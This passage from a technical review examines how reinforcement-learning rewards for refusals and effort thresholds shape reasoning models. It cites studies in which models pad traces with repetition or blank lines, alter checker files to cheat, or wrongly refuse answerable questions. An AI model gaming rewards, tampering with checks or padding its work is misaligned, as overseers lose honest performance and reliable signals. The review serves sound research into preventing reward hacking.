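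0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − m)/n

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct refusal, and 0 otherwise. A model that identifies the gap in sentence 10 and then refuses correctly scores 0.625 if it writes 40 sentences and 0.917 if it stops after 12.

After training, the models identified more of the questions that called for a refusal. Recall rose by 0.175 on average (14.7% according to the paper's abstract), and reasoning traces became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03.

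A reward for accuracy alone also raised recall, so shorter reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain. On the varied questions of AbstentionBench, accuracy-only training was better than SURE at prompting refusals. For subjective questions and false premises, recall rose from 0.46 to 0.61 with SURE and to 0.73 with the accuracy-only reward. The experiment shows that models can refuse more accurately while writing less, but it doesn't establish that the shorter reasoning causes the improvement.

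SURE also has a loophole, because delaying recognition of the gap raises the reward. A model that wrote 40 sentences and first mentioned the gap in sentence 38 would earn 0.975, more than the model that stopped after 12. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge this, but in their training runs the traces became shorter and the first mention stayed in about the same place or moved earlier, so the models apparently did not exploit it.

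The researchers also gave 126 people a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, and analysed the 83 who passed an attention check. These participants took about as long on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones, with an estimated difference of 3% and an interval from roughly 13% shorter to 21% longer. Harder maths problems tended to take longer when they had an answer, but difficulty had no clear effect on time when information was missing.

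The participants had seen examples of both types and knew that some questions had no answer. Their times included typing an explanation. The study is therefore a loose guide to how much thought a refusal needs, but it gives no reason to expect a good refusal to take longer. The original models typically identified missing information within the first quarter of their traces and then kept reasoning.

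Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained models to act on that recognition. In their method, Judge-Then-Solve, the model first examines whether the question contains enough information and writes a verdict. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must end its reasoning and refuse. Otherwise, it proceeds to solve the problem. The researchers taught this format with worked examples, then used GRPO to reward correct outcomes and behaviour that matched the verdict.

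| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, before → after | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that information was missing | 45.3% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 72.9% |
| Refused when information was missing | 18.6% → 88.5% | 21.1% → 72.4% |
| Average length on those questions, in tokens | 2,606 → 349 | 2,839 → 343 |
| Gave an answer on well-defined questions | 100% → 92.4% | 100% → 94.7% |
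| Correct on well-defined questions | 91.8% → 86.8% | 97.5% → 93.4% |

Before training, both models detected the gap more than twice as often as they refused. Afterwards, they refused almost every time they detected it, while writing about an eighth as much text. Reinforcement learning without the early verdict raised refusals to only 52.7% and 63.6%. However, the trained models also wrongly refused 5–8% of answerable questions (last two rows).

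Gu and colleagues also included a small length-based reward that depended on the type of question. Shorter attempts scored slightly higher when a model wrongly answered a question with missing information, while longer attempts scored slightly higher when it failed a well-defined question. A plain length penalty or an effort threshold would push length in only one direction, whatever the type of question.

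### Which unsolved problems justify a minimum

These results conflict less when the problems are grouped by why the model has no answer. A premise may be missing, the answer may lie in a large search space, or the problem may be at the limit of the model's ability.

A refusal can be correct after one reading when the question is missing a premise, so a minimum amount of effort makes no sense for these questions. For example, a question might ask for the total cost of some books without giving the price. Further work can't recover the price, and it gives the model time to assume one. Judge-Then-Solve responses to such questions average around 345 tokens, so with an effort threshold of 2,000 tokens, the average response would earn the lower reward for a quick refusal.

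Some faulty premises take a little work to expose, as when a false claim needs one lookup or an outdated bug report needs one test. In *HopRefusalBench*, search-enabled models refused correctly most often on false premises (17.1% to 59.0% of cases) and least often when a detail was missing (1.2% to 11.6%). Retrieved text can contradict a false claim, but it can't show which of several people the user meant. A designer could reasonably require the relevant check, but requiring a set amount of text would be a poor substitute.

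**When an answer is hidden in a large search space**, one failed search rules out very little. Suppose again that there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, but that each search has only a 5% chance of finding it if it is. Under the formula from Wang and colleagues, the chance that it is there is still 52% after six failures, compared with 2.3% in their example. Bringing the chance below 10% would take 51 failures instead of four.

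A search minimum makes the most sense in this case. It should count distinct searches or the share of the space covered, because the shopping agent had seen only one page in 88 and needed to see more. The size of the minimum depends on costs. With the costs in the example, a search with a 5% chance of finding existing information would not be worth making even once after the agent had asked. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that a casual conversation calls for an early stop, while legal research may need exhaustive coverage. An agent that stops early because of cost can still refuse honestly by saying that it did not find the answer, as long as it doesn't claim that no answer exists.

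**A limit of ability** lies between these cases. A model can't tell at first whether it can solve a hard maths problem, so it has little basis for refusing without an attempt. A failed attempt provides some evidence that it can't, but a new method may still work. Writing more within the same attempt doesn't count as trying a new method. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that, among problems from the AIME 2025 maths competition where a model gave both right and wrong answers, the longer response was more likely to be the wrong one in 72% of cases. Models may write more when an attempt is already going badly, so the length may not have caused the errors. Either way, a long trace is weak evidence that the model has tried everything it could.

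For these problems, requiring at least a few separate attempts is easier to defend than requiring a minimum reasoning length. This requirement is most useful if fresh attempts often succeed where the first one failed, which the designer can measure by sampling. If fresh attempts rarely succeed, a rule based on the estimated chance of success would let the model stop sooner.

Applying any of this requires knowing why the model didn't solve a training problem. Developers can exempt problems they made unanswerable themselves. On unlabelled problems, a short trace could mean that the model immediately noticed a missing premise or that it gave up too soon on a hard problem, and a length threshold would treat both cases the same.

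## Calculating what an effort threshold rewards

A threshold based on length also can't distinguish a refusal after real work from one after filler. How much this matters depends on whether real work or filler brings the model more reward on average. The derivations below are original reasoning from the reward rule, not published results, and their examples use invented numbers.

### When padding earns more than trying

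Suppose a model has no answer to a hard problem and has not yet reached the threshold k. It can pad, by filling the remaining tokens with restatements and then refusing, which earns r every time. Or it can spend the same tokens on a genuine attempt, which has three possible outcomes:

- With probability q, it finds the right answer and earns 1.
- With probability w, it ends in a confident wrong answer and earns −λ.
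- Otherwise, it refuses and earns r, because it has now passed the threshold.

The expected reward for the attempt is q − λw + (1 − q − w)r. Subtracting the r that padding earns leaves:

gain from trying = q(1 − r) − w(λ + r)

Compared with a refusal, each right answer gains 1 − r and each wrong answer loses λ + r. If trying produces right answers at rate q and wrong answers at rate w, its net gain over padding is q(1 − r) − w(λ + r). With r = 0.3, λ = 1 and w = 0.04, the net gain at q = 0.05 is 0.035 − 0.052 = −0.017, so padding earns more. At q = 0.10, it is 0.070 − 0.052 = +0.018, so trying earns more. The two earn the same when q is about 0.074.

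| Refusal reward r | Penalty λ | Chance of success (q) needed for trying to match padding, with w = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 30% |

Raising either r or λ makes padding more attractive, unless the model also learns to give fewer wrong answers.

The same condition can be written in terms of the break-even confidence. Trying earns more than padding only when:

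q / (q + w) > (r + λ) / (1 + λ)

The left side is the share of the attempt's answers that are right, and the right side is the break-even confidence, which is 65% in the example. The share is only 56% when q is 0.05, but 71% when q is 0.10. A model with accurate confidence estimates that answered only above 65% would never lose by trying, so padding earns more only when the model answers too often.

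On the hardest problems, q is close to zero, so the gain from trying approaches −0.052 if w stays at 0.04. The gain may well be lower, because models often give wrong answers to problems they can't solve. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, tested models on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. With eight numbers, Qwen3-8B was wrong more than 65% of the time. The most common failure was a plausible derivation with a hidden mistake, such as using a number twice. The incentive to pad is therefore strongest on the hardest problems, where the designer wants the model to refuse.

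The threshold k does not appear in the formula. If every refusal earned r regardless of length, comparing a genuine attempt with an immediate refusal would give the same formula. The threshold therefore doesn't increase the expected reward for trying relative to not trying. It makes a model that doesn't try use more tokens to earn r, which helps only if padding is harder to learn than giving up immediately.

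In economics, *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) points out that a scoring rule can reward people for reporting their beliefs honestly without giving them enough reason to gather costly information first. Similarly, a refusal reward may encourage a model to admit it has no answer without encouraging it to look for one.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider an evaluator who can't observe effort, only features that effort improves. They prove that if unwanted effort can produce the same features with less total effort, the evaluator can't induce the wanted effort with any scoring rule that never lowers the score for better features. Trace length is such a feature, and padding is probably the easier way to increase it if we count the risk of a wrong answer as part of the effort.

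Their classroom example suggests a solution. A unit of studying adds 2 to both a student's test score and homework score, while a unit of cheating adds 3 to just one of them. Cheating is the faster way to raise either score alone, but raising both by 2 takes 1⅓ units of cheating and only one unit of studying. A teacher can therefore make studying the best choice by weighting the two scores suitably. A reward for refusals would also need to include a measure that real work improves and padding doesn't.

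### Where each threshold design leads

A designer might change the shape of the threshold instead. The table shows the effect on a model that has no new approaches left to try at token 300 and will refuse. It assumes r = 0.3, r₀ = 0 and a limit of 8,000 tokens.

| Design | Reward for the refusal | Length that earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold | 0.3 from 2,000 tokens, 0 below | Any length from 2,000 tokens |
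| Reward rising with length | 0.3 × tokens / 8,000 | 8,000 tokens |
| Threshold that varies with difficulty | 0.3 from that problem's threshold, 0 below | Any length from that problem's threshold |
| Hard threshold and a charge per token | As for the hard threshold, minus 0.0001 per token | Exactly 2,000 tokens, earning 0.1 |

**A reward that rises with length** is the worst of these for padding, because extra text keeps increasing the reward until the model reaches a cap. Some published rewards for search work this way. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes a method called ReZero that adds a bonus for every retry, with smaller bonuses for later ones, as long as the output has a valid format.

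The length reward that Gu and colleagues use for failures on well-defined questions, including refusals, also has this shape. It runs from −0.1 for the shortest failed response in the batch to +0.1 for the longest. The reward depends on relative length, so it doesn't stop growing at any fixed length. But refusing a well-defined question scores a full point lower than answering it wrongly, so the length bonus can't make refusing the better choice.

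Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, avoid rewarding failed effort by multiplying the effort bonus by the reward for correctness. Each tool call adds 0.5% to that reward, up to 30 calls. They warn that rewarding tool calls unconditionally could encourage redundant searches. A failed search earns no bonus, so a refusal gains nothing, whether it is padded or honest. A model can still increase its reward by padding a successful search. Making 30 calls instead of 5 adds about 0.11 to the reward for a fully correct answer, before any penalties for repetition.

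**A threshold that varies with difficulty** makes more sense if it falls as problems get harder than if it rises. A rising threshold would require the most padding where refusals are most justified. With a high threshold where the model usually succeeds and a low one where it almost never does, the model could refuse hopeless problems quickly, and on easier ones q would usually be high enough that a real attempt would earn more reward on average than padding.

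This design depends on good estimates of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues estimated the model's chance of success on each question before training on refusals, but they used the estimates to adjust r instead of a threshold. Such estimates go out of date as the model improves. The model also has to estimate difficulty itself, and if it can't determine which threshold applies, it can pad to the highest one without penalty.

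A penalty per token stops refusals from growing far beyond the threshold, but it has to be small. In the example, refusing at token 300 earns a reward of −0.03 after the penalty. A padded refusal earns more than this only if the threshold is below 3,300 tokens. With a higher threshold, the model does best by refusing at token 300, so the threshold has no effect.

The penalty also applies to genuine attempts. One that needs 1,000 tokens beyond the threshold loses an extra 0.1, so the chance of success it needs to match padding rises from 7.4% to about 22%.

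Tsvilodub and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.0001 per token without an effort threshold. They exempted the first 200 tokens for three of their models and the first 512 for the fourth. The average length of reasoning traces fell from 1,261 to 243 tokens on unanswerable questions and from 1,055 to 275 on answerable ones, and lengths became more uniform. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.09, compared with 0.03 under their own reward. The traces shrank almost to the exempt length, which suggests that models can learn to stay close to a cutoff in a length rule.

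On questions that need searching, *SAAS* (2026) penalizes only searches beyond the smallest number used in any correct response to the same question. This method can't determine how much effort to allow before a refusal on the hardest problems, because there is no correct response to count from.

### Quick refusals when a premise is missing

All these designs need a value for r₀, the reward for refusing below the threshold. This choice matters most for questions with a missing premise, where a quick refusal may be the best response.

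If the model notices at token 300 that the earlier question about books gives no price, then with r = 0.3 and λ = 1 it can refuse at once and earn r₀, pad to the threshold and earn 0.3, or make up a price and probably earn −1. The break-even formula also gives the probability of being right above which guessing earns more than a quick refusal.

| r₀ | Extra reward for padding instead of refusing at once | Guessing beats a quick refusal when its chance of being right is above |
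|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 65% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 25% |
| −1 | 1.3 | 0% |

When r₀ equals −λ, as in the last row, an honest quick refusal gets the same penalty as a made-up answer. If a guess has any chance of being counted as correct, guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing at once. Padding is also more valuable than in any other row.

Guan and colleagues found that a model refused less often when refusals and errors got the same score. They trained Qwen3-14B on Countdown with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else, including refusals of any length, and refusals fell from 7.9% to 2.2%. When they gave refusals a reward of 0 instead, the rate rose to 24.6%. The model was refusing hard puzzles rather than questions with missing premises, but the incentive is similar.

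Raising r₀ towards r protects honest quick refusals but weakens the threshold, which has no effect when r₀ = r. A designer who knows which questions lack a premise can avoid this trade-off by scoring them separately. Gu and colleagues give a task reward of 1 for refusing a question with missing information and −1 for refusing a well-defined one.

### Equal reinforcement in a group of eight

Even when trying earns more on average, GRPO doesn't separate genuine refusals from padded ones. The group below has eight responses to one problem, with r = 0.3, r₀ = 0 and λ = 1. Their mean reward is 0.025, with a standard deviation of about 0.65.

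| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer after genuine work | 1 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Refusal after genuine work, past the threshold | 2 | 0.3 | +0.42 |
| Refusal after padding, past the threshold | 2 | 0.3 | +0.42 |
| Refusal below the threshold | 1 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Wrong answer after genuine work | 2 | −1 | −1.58 |

Padded refusals receive the same advantage as genuine ones, so training makes both more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call sets of different behaviours that receive the same score "equivalence classes". The genuine and padded refusals here form one such class.

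Genuine attempts do worse on average than padded refusals in this group. The five genuine attempts have an average advantage of −0.16, because the two wrong answers outweigh the one success, while the padded refusals average +0.42. Training would still strongly favour the correct answer, but it would also discourage the work that led to the errors.

Increasing r makes this worse. If r were 0.6, the padded refusals' advantage would rise to +0.59 and the correct answer's would fall to +1.14. The correct answer would still earn 1, but the higher refusal rewards would change the group's mean and standard deviation. Pan and colleagues call this the coupling problem. They avoid it by adjusting the refusals' advantages after normalisation, which leaves the other advantages unchanged. But their adjustment would treat genuine and padded refusals in the same group alike.

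### Why a model might not learn to pad

The calculation shows which behaviour earns more, but training can only reinforce responses that the model already produces. If its refusals range from 300 to 1,100 tokens and the threshold is 2,000, they all earn r₀, so training doesn't favour the longer ones. A reward that rises with length would favour each small increase, so it could teach padding more easily.

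In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) show that models can miss an exploit that would earn reward. They gave eight models a version of Countdown where they could either solve the puzzle or alter the files used to check it. During reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at solving the puzzle.

The result changed when the researchers first trained these six models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which happened to involve cheating. During later reinforcement learning, cheating peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, but stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B. Designers should therefore check worked examples for padded refusals. A model may also discover padding more easily than it discovers how to alter a test, since ordinary reasoning already contains some repetition. Later experiments on rewarding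 length give more direct evidence.

Honest work could also be easier to reinforce than padding. A model that keeps working will solve many of the easier problems in its training set, and each success earns more than a padded refusal. If the habit of working carries over to harder problems, the model may keep trying even where padding would earn slightly more. But a training set with mostly hard problems would provide few of these successes.

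Models also don't always respond to rewards as the formula predicts. When Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a refusal reward of 0 or 0.5, it refused less than 1% of Countdown puzzles either way. They argue that models sample too few refusals to learn from. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 8B model started with more refusals than the 14B model, which did learn to refuse. Still, when the researchers rewrote failed attempts as refusals and added them to training, the 8B model's refusal rate reached 37.2%.

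The relative effects of r and λ may also differ from those in the formula. Moon cites a study in which the reward for abstaining affected models' choices much more than the penalty for errors did.

Finally, q can grow with practice. A model that kept attempting hard problems might raise its q from 5%, where padding earned more than trying, to 10%, where trying earned more. If the model started padding instead, it would stop getting that practice.

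Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, address this by mostly withholding the refusal reward until the model stops improving. They trained search agents and gave refusals a reward of 0.5 only when no response in the group was correct. Early in training, they used this reward only if refusals fell below 5% of responses. Once validation accuracy levelled off, they used it more widely, except on questions where the model still produced many different answers.

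With this method, Qwen2.5-3B refused 16.8% of questions and answered 44.8% correctly. Without the two controls on when the reward applied, it refused 35.2% and answered 37.8% correctly. The controls didn't depend on response length, so delaying the refusal reward can protect early practice without an effort threshold.

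## Choosing a measure of effort: what happened when training rewarded length

The calculations above show when padding earns more reward than trying, but they can't show whether a model will learn to pad. That depends partly on how the designer measures effort. A program has to be able to compute the measure for every response, and every candidate measure can increase without the model doing any useful work.

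| Measure of effort | Cheapest way to raise it | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the trace | Add blank lines or repeat a passage | Only the trace |
| Reasoning steps | Split one step across several lines | A fixed format, such as numbered steps |
| Marked reflections | Insert "wait" or "alternatively" without changing the method | A list of words |
| Tool calls or searches | Reword the last query slightly | A log of the calls |
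| Verified progress, such as passed tests | Choose the easiest parts, or alter the checker | A way to check partial results |

Verified progress is the hardest measure of effort to fake, but many problems have no partial results to check. An agent that searches ten archives for a missing document may work hard and still have no progress to verify. Models can also learn to tamper with the checker, as some did in the Countdown experiments by altering the files that checked their answers. A designer could have another model grade the steps instead, but models can learn to exploit such graders too.

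Searches leave a log that a program can inspect, but they take very few tokens to produce. Suppose a rule requires five searches before a refusal, and an agent has run out of ideas after one. It could satisfy the rule by rewording its first query four times, which would add 80 tokens of filler at perhaps 20 tokens per query. In the earlier example with a threshold of 2,000 tokens, a model that was stuck at token 300 needed 1,700 tokens of filler. The designer could count only searches that return new documents, but an unrelated query also returns new documents.

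Agents already make needless searches without being rewarded for them. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues broke a search tool, most agents kept using it after judging its results useless, so rewarding the number of searches would reinforce behaviour that is already common. Nong and colleagues warned of this risk, but they did not test it by training a model with an unconditional bonus for tool calls.

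The more direct evidence comes from training runs that rewarded length, or words and lines that suggest reasoning, in any kind of response. The refusal experiments in the earlier sections rewarded refusals without requiring a minimum length. None of these experiments rewarded refusals only above an effort threshold, so applying their results to that rule is an inference.

### Longer traces through repetition

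Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, wanted a model to think for longer about problems it was failing, which is also the aim of an effort threshold. They started with Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, and taught it to write long traces by fine-tuning it on examples from a stronger model. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 7,500 competition maths problems, using what they call a cosine reward. If L is the length of a response and L_max is the limit, the reward is:

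b + ½ × (a − b) × (1 + cos(π × L / L_max))

Here a is the reward at length zero and b is the reward at full length. (The formula printed in the paper has these two the wrong way round.) For correct answers, a was 2 and b was 1, so a shorter solution earned slightly more. For wrong answers, a was −10 and b was 0, so a longer failure lost less. A response that hit the limit of 14,336 tokens got −10 whatever it contained. The formula gives these rewards:

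| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| 14,336 (the limit) | −10 | −10 |

Lengthening a response from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens lowers the score of a correct answer by 0.7 points and raises that of a wrong answer by 7.1. The reward had no separate score for refusals, so "I can't solve this" would have counted as a wrong answer and scored better the later it came.

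Under a plain reward of 1 for correct answers, the model's traces grew until they reached the limit, and training accuracy dropped to near zero. At first, the cosine reward made length and accuracy more stable, and the model did better on several tests. With enough training, however, the model began repeating itself to lengthen its traces on hard questions instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues treat as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

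They found that low training accuracy made the problem worse. When most answers are wrong, most responses fall in the right-hand column of the table, where extra length brings the largest gain. Problems that the model usually fails are therefore the first place to look for padding.

Yeo and colleagues reduced the repetition with a penalty. A program finds any sequence of 40 tokens that has already appeared in the response and gives each token in the repeat a penalty of 0.05. A repeated passage of 400 tokens loses 20 points in total, while a wrong answer could gain at most 10 from length. Adding the penalty to the cosine reward made traces shorter and improved test results.

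The penalty worked best when it fell mainly on the repeated text. Yeo and colleagues controlled this with a discount factor, which sets how much a penalty late in the response counts against earlier tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 50.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It scored 55.7% after training with an undiscounted penalty, and about 58% when the penalty counted less against earlier tokens.

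This penalty applies only to exact repeats. A model could restate the same idea in new words, or repeat a 30-token sentence with different text on either side, without being penalized.

Counting words such as "alternatively" is not a good way to measure effort, because neither a high count nor a low one is a reliable sign of useful work. The word became rarer when the model padded its responses. In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues discounted the reward for correctness so that it reached mainly the last part of each response. The model then abandoned approaches too quickly, and "alternatively" became more common. With the strongest discount, its MATH-500 score was 47.9%, lower than before reinforcement learning.

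### Paying for length or for reflective words

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tested a simpler length reward. It was the response's length as a fraction of the limit, plus 1 for a correct answer or minus 1 for a wrong one. Any correct answer still scored higher than any wrong one, but every extra token raised the score whether the answer was correct or wrong.

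They also tried three ways to favour longer responses without paying for length:

- Train only on questions where the correct responses were longer, on average, than the wrong ones.
- Train on the longest correct response and the shortest wrong one, where the correct one was longer.
- Leave out responses that the limit had cut off, so that running out of room carried no penalty.

All four methods made responses longer and less accurate, and the explicit length reward lengthened them most. As responses grew longer, the share that finished before the limit tended to fall. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, reran the explicit length reward and found that by step 54 the limit was cutting off 52.9% of responses.

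Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking. Accuracy fell at least partly because some answers were unfinished, so we can't infer from the drop how much of the extra text was filler. But the result does show that a model can learn to write more even when the extra text makes its answers worse.

A fifth method did not have this effect on accuracy. It added 0.05 to the reward each time the model used "however", "but", "wait", "verify" or "alternatively", up to a maximum of 20 words. Responses still became longer. The cap may have helped, because the model gained nothing by using more than 20 of these words. But stable accuracy doesn't show that the model rechecked its work each time it wrote "wait". If a model had to reach a minimum on this measure before refusing, it could do so very easily by fitting all 20 words into a few lines.

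Chen and colleagues also measured the length of correct and wrong answers from existing reasoning models. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, correct answers on a set of 500 maths problems averaged 3,295 tokens and wrong ones 14,442. On the harder AIME 2024, the averages were 7,634 and 19,420. Harder problems probably explain part of the gap, because they produce both longer answers and more errors. Even so, a threshold of 8,000 tokens would be above the average length of correct answers in both sets and well below the average for wrong answers on AIME.

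Length is also an unreliable sign of improvement. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B without any length bonus, its AIME accuracy rose from 2% to 37% and its responses became longer. A much smaller model, which already wrote long traces, improved from 29% to 39% while its responses became slightly shorter. They conclude that longer responses result from better performance and do not cause it.

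### A token minimum filled with blank lines

*Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) used a reward much closer to an effort threshold. It used GRPO to train models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to answer questions about charts. A response of 150 to 400 tokens earned 1 point whether or not the answer was right, and a correct answer also earned 1 point. Other rewards covered the format, the type of chart, the data table behind it and the similarity of the reasoning to a reference trace.

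Some responses reached the minimum by adding newline characters or repeating identical steps. Sinha and colleagues often saw this in small models that did not reliably write reasoning traces and were suddenly rewarded for writing much longer ones. It usually happened early in training and could cause a collapse from which the model never recovered.

Under the revised reward, a response earned 0.5 points once it reached 100 tokens and the full point only above 150, so that traces would lengthen gradually. A response with more than five newlines in a row now earned nothing for length.

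A model that usually writes 90 tokens can reach the lower step with a small change, but a redundant sentence works just as well as a useful one. The newline rule would also miss repeated sentences, or groups of five newlines separated by a word. The reward for resembling a reference trace may have discouraged some of this padding.

Sinha and colleagues don't report how often the padding occurred or compare training with and without the two changes. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026) gives the same account of the method, so the two papers amount to one observation that a token minimum can produce crude padding. This doesn't establish how likely such padding is.

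### Length and line rewards with better results

Xin and colleagues obtained good results from a length reward that never checked whether the answer was right. A response earned 1 point for presenting its answer in the correct mathematical format, plus a length reward that peaked at half the limit. With x as the length divided by the limit, the length reward was:

- 1 − (1 − 2x)² for responses up to half the limit
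- 1 − 2(2x − 1)² for longer ones

The limit was 3,072 tokens. A response of 768 tokens earned 0.75 for length, one of 1,536 earned the maximum of 1, one of 2,304 earned 0.5, and one that used the whole limit got −1. A response in the wrong format could not earn a positive total.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, averaged 36.6% on three maths tests before training. The table gives its average after training with each reward.

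| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 53.0% |
| Format only | 51.6% |
| Format and length | 56.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the format reward, and the length reward added 5.2 points. It added between 0.1 and 5.3 points in five other models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses first became shorter as the model dropped redundant text, then grew by about 14% while accuracy improved.

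The method did not eliminate padding. On complex problems, the model sometimes kept switching between approaches and repeating phrases. Xin and colleagues suggest it may have been exploiting the length reward. When they moved the reward's peak to the full length limit, responses quickly grew until the limit cut them off, much as they had under the reward from Chen and colleagues.

This result also may not apply to refusals. Xin and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each problem and measured the share of problems that the model solved at least once. Training with the format-and-length reward raised this share from 63.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, which is one extra problem out of 30, and barely changed it on the other two tests. The model had mostly become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about longer attempts at problems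 the model can't solve, which are the ones where a designer wants a refusal.

In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) looked for padding under a reward that counted lines. They had a language model write 50 reward functions and tested each by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 steps on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Every run also used fixed rewards for format and correct answers throughout training.

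The best of the 50 rewards gave 1 point for one line of thinking, 2 for two lines, 3 for three or more, and −1 for no thinking. With this reward, the model answered 64.9% of test problems correctly in the required format, compared with 43.8% under the fixed rewards alone.

A model could exploit this reward by padding, so Ahmadi and colleagues examined the trained model's responses to 1,319 test problems. The responses averaged 6.13 lines of thinking, about twice the number needed for the full bonus. Correct responses averaged 6.47 lines and wrong ones 5.51, and the correct ones also contained more arithmetic. The researchers argue that if the model had been padding with empty lines, the two averages would have been similar or reversed.

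This is reasonable evidence that the extra lines were not just filler, but the test was easy. The reward ignored blank lines, so the model had no reason to add them. It also gave no credit beyond the third line, and these problems usually take several steps. The audit therefore can't show what the model would do if the reward required more lines than a problem needed.

Another of the 50 rewards, "thinking_length_range", performed badly. Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the rewards by F1, a score that combines correct answers with use of the required format. The model scored 0.172 with this reward and 0.609 with the fixed rewards alone. They attribute this failure and two others to heavy penalties that applied whether or not the answer was correct.

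### Why the results differ

The five main experiments differ in how much they rewarded the measure of effort and where that reward stopped growing. The table's second column gives the largest difference that the measure alone could make to a response's total reward.

| Experiment | Largest effect of the measure | Gain from being right instead of wrong | Bonus stopped growing at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
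| Yeo and colleagues, cosine reward | Almost 10, for wrong answers | 1 to 12, depending on length | The limit | Repetition on hard questions |
| Chen and colleagues, length reward | 1 | 2 | The limit | Longer responses, lower accuracy |
| Sinha and colleagues, token minimum | 1 | 1 | 150 tokens | Newlines and repeated steps |
| Xin and colleagues, format and length | 2 | None | 1,536 tokens | Higher accuracy, some repetition |
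| Ahmadi and colleagues, line count | 4 | Up to 4.5 | Three lines | No sign of simple padding |

Whether a model pads probably depends more on how the minimum compares with what it would write anyway than on the size of the bonus. The line count could change the reward almost as much as a correct answer could, yet the audit found no simple padding, perhaps because the minimum was three lines and the model wrote six. The chart models had a smaller bonus and did pad. Their minimum was 150 tokens, and they often wrote little reasoning.

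An effort threshold for refusals has to resemble the second case, because it only has an effect if k is higher than the point where the model would otherwise give up. The designer is deliberately asking for more text than the model would write on its own, so the line-count result is only weak reassurance about this rule.

Difficulty probably matters too. Yeo and colleagues saw the repetition on hard questions, and Xin and colleagues saw repeated phrases on complex ones. On school-level problems, a model has more useful things to write and more chances to earn the larger reward for a correct answer.

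The starting model affects what training can reinforce. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve many of its problems, so training it towards longer responses could bring out methods it already had. The small chart models had fewer methods to bring out. Xin and colleagues expect limited gains from weaker models.

Longer training gives a model more opportunities to find an exploit. In the run where repetition appeared, Yeo and colleagues made eight passes through 7,500 problems, sampling 16 responses per problem each time, or 960,000 responses. The format-and-length run produced about 102,400 in its first 100 steps, so a short trial could miss padding that would appear in a full run. But the chart models padded early, so padding doesn't always require long training.

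These experiments also used different tasks and algorithms, and none varied these factors one at a time. The explanations are hypotheses that a designer would need to test on their own model.

With GRPO, making the bonus smaller may not help, just as the size of r made no difference in groups without a correct answer. Suppose four responses to a hard problem are all wrong and are 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens long. If their rewards differ only by a bonus proportional to length, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Dividing the bonus by 100 leaves these advantages unchanged.

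Sinha and colleagues used a version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation or by 1, whichever is larger, so a small bonus stays small. If two of four wrong responses earned the length point, the advantages would be +0.5 and −0.5 instead of +1 and −1. Halving the bonus would reduce them to +0.25 and −0.25. The models still padded their responses, so this change can weaken the incentive to pad without removing it.

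## Checking the training algorithm for pressure on length

Reasoning traces can grow during training even when the reward has no length term. So if traces get longer after a designer adds an effort threshold, the threshold may not be the cause. Some of the growth may come from how the algorithm turns rewards into updates, and some from the choice of training problems.

### How GRPO treats long and short responses

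GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and divides it by the number of tokens in that response. Suppose a group contains two correct answers and two wrong ones, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If a wrong answer is 500 tokens long, training discourages each of its tokens with a weight of 0.002. If it is 5,000 tokens long, the weight is 0.0002.

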